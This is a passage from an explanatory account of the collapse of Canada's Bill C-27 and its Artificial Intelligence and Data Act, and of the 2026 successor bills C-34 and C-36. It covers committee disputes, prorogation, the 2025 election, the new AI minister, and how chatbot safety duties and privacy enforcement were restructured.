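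On 21 November, members met to discuss their agenda. "Where the hell are the amendments from the government on Bill C-27?" Masse asked, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence Number 146* (2024). Perkins said that Champagne had asked the opposition parties in the autumn what it would take to pass the bill, and they had told him. Perkins added that Champagne had promised to return with changes to both the tribunal and the AI part, but had not done so. Turnbull said the government had been "working very diligently" on options, but did not describe any.

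Turnbull had spent the first hour of that meeting on his own motion to study carbon pricing and the effects of climate change on industry. The committee adopted it after several rounds of amendments. Perkins then proposed two meetings on a $2.1 billion federal loan to Telesat, a satellite company. Bernard Généreux, a Quebec Conservative, wanted to hold them immediately after the study the House had ordered. Turnbull objected that C-27 should come next. Généreux answered that two meetings would make little difference, and that members could not even plan work on the bill until Champagne responded. Masse said he would not wait for "this unicorn to pop up". The committee adopted Généreux's timing 6 to 5, with the Liberals opposed.

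That vote is the closest the committee came to a decision to extend the pause. Mondaq reports that the committee "confirmed" on 21 November that the bill would stay paused until at least February 2025, but the transcript contains no motion to that effect. The date follows from the calendar, since the transfer study would last until the Christmas break, the House was due back on 27 January, and the Telesat meetings would come first. Lightbound had told members that they were "not getting there this session", meaning before the break. In December, the committee turned to government spending estimates and the transfer study, as openparliament.ca's transcript of one meeting shows.

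### The House deadlock and prorogation

By then, the House was also deadlocked over SDTC. In June, it had ordered the government to hand over documents about the fund so that they could go to the police. The government supplied some with parts blacked out and withheld others. In the autumn, the Conservatives argued that this breached the House's privileges, its collective rights as a legislature. Debate on a question of privilege takes priority over almost all other business, and this one continued for most of the autumn. The Liberals said that handing over unredacted papers would threaten police independence and people's Charter rights, while the Conservatives said the government only had to obey the order.

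The industry committee met on 16 more days after 26 September despite the deadlock. The deadlock would have affected C-27 once the bill returned to the House.

On 6 January 2025, Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister once the Liberals had chosen a new leader, and that the Governor General had agreed to prorogue Parliament until 24 March. Some law-firm notes date the prorogation to 5 January. Bill C-27 died with clause 2 unfinished, and members had never voted on CPC-9 or on Perkins's subamendment to it.

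## After January 2025: the election, the AI minister and the debate over reviving AIDA

After the prorogation, people who had followed Bill C-27 disagreed about why it had failed. Some blamed AIDA's contents and how the government had written it, while others blamed the politicians who handled the bill.

### Competing explanations

In a 17 January 2025 essay, Attard-Frost argued that the government had developed AIDA mostly in private with selected industry representatives, and that the act neglected the people most in need of protection. The Canadian Labour Congress had asked the government to rethink the act around human, labour and privacy rights. Amnesty International and the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund had told the committee that the act did too little for racialised communities, women and gender minorities. Attard-Frost judged the November 2023 amendments "too little too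 late". These criticisms explain why so many groups opposed AIDA, but not why the committee stopped at clause 2, which concerned privacy.

Barry Sookman, senior counsel at the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, also pointed to the lack of public consultation. He told the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) that the next government would probably consult on AI before deciding how to regulate it. In the same article, Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, called C-27 "the product of considerable consultation, revision, debate and discussion". Both descriptions are fair if Scassa's applies mainly to the bill's privacy acts, which, unlike AIDA, had a predecessor in 2020.

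The law firm McInnes Cooper drew lessons for a future AI law in a note on Mondaq. It wanted rules close enough to those of Canada's trading partners that each side could recognise the other's compliance checks. It also wanted the law to cover government, because people can't switch to another provider when a tax or immigration office uses AI badly. The firm doubted that Parliament's power over trade covered activities such as a computer science professor's basic research. It thought the AI commissioner should be an independent officer of Parliament, though the Commissioner of Competition, one of the models it cited for the role, heads a bureau within ISED.

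McInnes Cooper would also have exempted most research and development, arguing that AI creates risks only when someone deploys it. But a model that can access outside systems can also create risks during testing.

Constantine Karbaliotis, of the law firm nNovation, told IAPP that committee delays meant to deny the government a "win" had done far more damage than Trudeau's resignation, and that all parties were responsible for updating privacy law. Colin Deacon, a Nova Scotia senator who supported the privacy reforms, complained of "political indifference" in the government and "bickering and gamesmanship" in the committee. He thought privacy reform would have passed with more political will, but was unsure about AIDA, which he called the most challenging part.

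Deacon's comments appear in The Hill Times' *Canada remains at the 'wrong end of the data vacuum'*, where he also complains that the government withheld its written amendments until testimony had ended. That is wrong, since the committee had the AIDA wording more than two months before the last witnesses appeared. His complaint about the slow start is stronger, because 15 months passed between the bill's introduction and its first committee hearing.

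### The election and two new ministers

In January 2025, many observers expected a Conservative government to decide what came next. IAPP cited the polling site 338Canada, which projected that the party would win between 208 and 255 seats, with 172 needed for a majority. The Conservatives had not published a definitive position on AI regulation. Attard-Frost expected the party to promote the industry and legislate only on particular high-risk uses, based on remarks by Perkins and Rempel Garner.

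Mark Carney, a former central banker, succeeded Trudeau in March and called an election for 28 April. The Liberal campaign's AI proposals focused on computing infrastructure and on helping businesses adopt the technology. The Liberals won 169 of the 343 seats, three short of a majority, and the Conservatives won 144. Perkins, Williams and Masse lost their seats. The NDP fell to seven members, too few for recognised party status, so it lost its guaranteed place on committees.

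In January, Karbaliotis had predicted that if the Liberals stayed in power, they would probably bring back C-27 without AIDA and perhaps pursue a separate AI law later.

On 13 May 2025, Carney appointed Evan Solomon, a former broadcaster who had just won the seat of Toronto Centre, as Canada's first minister of artificial intelligence. Under Trudeau, AI had been one of the industry minister's many responsibilities. AI now had its own minister, but he still had to both promote the industry and develop rules for it.

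Lightbound became minister of government transformation, public works and procurement in the same cabinet. He was responsible for much of the government's purchasing, while other ministers were responsible for AI legislation.

### Would AIDA come back?

In a speech on 10 June 2025, Solomon said Canada had put too much weight on warnings and regulation and should make sure its economy benefited from AI. He also doubted that Canada could achieve much by regulating AI on its own when the United States and China did not want constraints.

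On 16 September, Solomon told reporters after a cabinet meeting that the government would not revive all of C-27, "but part of it", chiefly the privacy and data provisions. He hoped to introduce them by "late fall". According to The Hill Times, he gave no clear date for AI legislation and did not say whether it would be a separate bill. He did promise policies on AI adoption and on "sovereign" cloud computing and data, meaning services under Canadian control. AIDA was therefore not part of the government's immediate plans, although Solomon had not ruled out an AI law.

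Civil liberties groups still wanted a broad AI law. Tamir Israel of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association told The Hill Times that it should be separate from privacy reform, the association's first priority. He objected to AIDA's national-security exception because it covered both the government's own tools and private tools used in a broadly defined security context. He also wanted limits on facial recognition in public places, like those in the European Union.

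There was also a trade argument for a broad law. Scassa said the Trudeau government had been working to have compliance with AIDA's standards accepted under the EU's AI Act, so that Canadian companies could keep selling there. Abandoning AIDA put that at risk. But Scassa wanted AIDA separated from any new privacy bill so that the privacy reforms could move faster. Deacon agreed that privacy reform should come first and thought Canada should "take its time to get it right" on AI.

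Sookman could imagine the Conservatives taking a narrower approach, legislating on matters such as deepfakes and the transparency of AI models. Such a law is easier to write because Parliament can name the product or practice it wants to control, whereas AIDA's drafters had to define "high-impact" across the whole economy. But a narrow law does not cover harms outside its chosen subjects.

Sookman also thought a Conservative government might be reluctant to introduce any AI bill right away, preferring to stay close to US policy. Karbaliotis expected such a government to favour the hands-off approach he predicted from the Trump administration. Neither lawyer was arguing that Canada should have no AI law.

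Attard-Frost proposed that unions, professional associations and community groups make their own rules in the meantime. American writers' and actors' unions had won terms on AI after their 2023 strikes, and bodies such as the Canadian Bar Association and Manitoba's College of Physicians and Surgeons had issued guidance to their members. Such rules can work well within a profession, but they give little protection to someone like a job applicant rejected by an employer's software.

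### The 2026 strategy and the chatbot bill

Solomon missed his late 2025 target for the privacy bill. The government announced a strategy and two bills within 11 days in June 2026.

Carney launched the strategy, AI for All, on 4 June (Government of Canada, 2026). In an interview the next month, Solomon summed it up as "trust, opportunity, and sovereign control". Asked why the government should promote one technology, he compared AI to broadband and to the pencils and pens that schools provide (Soltys, 2026). According to the law firm Fasken (2026), the government indicated in the strategy that the privacy bill would contain no stand-alone AI rules.

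The first of the two bills was C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which Marc Miller, the minister of Canadian identity and culture, introduced on 10 June. Most of it concerns social media, including a ban on accounts for children under 16, but it would also place a "duty to act responsibly" on companies that run AI chatbots.

*Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), as introduced, defines a chatbot service as a publicly accessible AI system that converses in a human-like way and could simulate a sustained relationship with a user. The definition depends on what the system can do, so a general assistant could qualify as well as an app sold as a companion. The bill's duties would apply only to services above a user threshold set by the cabinet and to smaller services that the cabinet designated because they posed a significant risk of harm.

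A company running such a service would have to:

- take adequate measures against the chatbot giving users harmful content, which the bill defines in seven categories, including child sexual abuse material, incitement to violence and terrorist content
- interrupt the conversation if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously hurt someone, and direct the user to a crisis service with a human on the other end
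- reduce the risk of the chatbot posing as a human or a licensed professional, encouraging violence or self-harm, or manipulating users into an attachment that cuts them off from other people
- give users a way to report problems and a person to contact
- submit a digital safety plan to a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission

The bill sets no minimum age for chatbots. Miller said they could be very damaging to children but were also useful in education and in the government's AI strategy, according to the Saskatchewan radio station CKOM.

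The day after the bill was introduced, the blogger arcanistzed called it "a step in the right direction" in *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, but found its chatbot provisions too narrow, too vague and out of touch with how companies build and deploy AI. The bill's text supports the charge of vagueness. For social media, it lists factors for judging whether a company's measures against harmful content are adequate, such as their effectiveness and the size of the service, but the equivalent section on chatbots lists none.

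### What returned from Bill C-27

Solomon introduced the privacy bill, C-36, on 15 June. It would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules with a Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. Éloïse Gratton's *The Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (Bill C-36)* describes the proposed act as "substantially similar" to the CPPA apart from several updates, notably in enforcement.

The new act would keep some rules on automated decisions. Companies would have to explain automated predictions, recommendations or decisions that could have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, and describe in their privacy policies their use of the systems that make them. However, WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the Future of Canada's Federal Private-Sector Privacy Law* finds no equivalent of AIDA in the bill. The table compares C-27, including the government's proposed changes to AIDA, with the two bills of 2026.

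| In Bill C-27 | In the 2026 bills |
|---|---|
| CPPA | Largely revived in C-36 |
| Privacy tribunal | Not revived; a new commission reviews penalties |
| Assess and reduce the risks of high-impact AI | For chatbots only, in C-34 |
| Assess and reduce the risk of biased output | No general duty |
| Test general-purpose AI and get an outside assessment before release | No successor |
| Make AI identify itself to users | Partly revived for chatbots in C-34 |
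| Help the public recognise AI-made output | C-34 requires social media companies to label some of it |
| Prison for the most serious AI offences | No successor; C-34 rules out imprisonment |

Hiring software, for example, was in the first of AIDA's seven high-impact classes, so its developers and users would have had to look for unjustified discrimination and reduce it. Under C-36, a company covered by the act might have to explain the software's decision to an applicant, but would have no duty like AIDA's to check the system for bias beforehand.

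The gap is just as wide for advanced AI. C-34 covers what a chatbot tells its users and how it behaves towards them. It would not require developers to test new models for dangerous abilities before release, and its definition of a chatbot service would exclude models that a company uses only internally.

### A regulator "with teeth"

C-36 would settle the tribunal dispute in a way that neither side had proposed in 2024. It would create no tribunal, but it would also take oversight of private-sector privacy away from the Privacy Commissioner. The commission created by C-34, renamed the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, would handle both investigations and fines.

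The cabinet would appoint the commission's five members, according to Gowling WLG. One would serve as Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner, investigating complaints and issuing notices that could include orders and penalties. The wider commission would review those notices, and companies could appeal certain decisions to the Federal Court, according to Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026). The government had thus agreed to let one institution both investigate and adjudicate, which its officials had resisted in 2024, but it kept a second layer of review.

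Solomon promoted the plan at an AI conference in Montreal on 16 September 2026. "We are setting up to do all this—a regulator with teeth", he said, one that could impose "billions of dollars in fines". McLauchlan (2026), in *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"*, gives the maximum penalty as $10 million or 3% of global revenue. At 3%, a $2 billion fine requires revenue of about $67 billion, so only the largest technology companies could face fines of that size. The government's framework for data centres, released that month, asked companies to follow guidelines on responsible development but did not require them to.

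In its petition *Fix Bill C-36*, the digital rights group OpenMedia warned that the commission would answer to Solomon, whose job includes attracting AI investment. Critics had raised a similar concern about AIDA's commissioner, who would have worked inside ISED. The commission would have its own members, making it more independent of the minister than that official, but less so than the Privacy Commissioner, who reports to Parliament. In November, OpenMedia also urged the House heritage committee to strengthen the commission's independence, as Schuler reports in *OpenMedia to CHPC*.

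### The bills in Parliament

C-34 moved faster than C-27 had. The House debated it in October 2026 and sent it to the heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November. Much of the argument was about the social media ban. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, objected that companies would have to exclude under-16s first and could seek exemptions only later, from a regulator that did not yet exist. Jacob Mantle, a Conservative, told the House that the government estimated the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to appoint members and make rules.

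Geist also criticised the government for leaving dozens of important questions to regulations, which had been a common complaint about AIDA. One member defended the approach by claiming that a bill settling everything would run to 1,500 pages.

By 5 December, the committee had one day of testimony left and expected to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Miller had said he was open to changes. But unlike Champagne with C-27, he had a Liberal majority, so he could decide which opposition amendments to take seriously.

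C-36 started more slowly. Parliament of Canada's *C-36, 45th Parliament, 1st session* (2026) showed no second-reading debate by late July. Rijo (2026) noted in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* that the bill was still awaiting the autumn session in mid-September. Geist estimated that the new privacy law would not take effect until about 2030, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026). That would be ten years after the government introduced its first attempt, Bill C-11.
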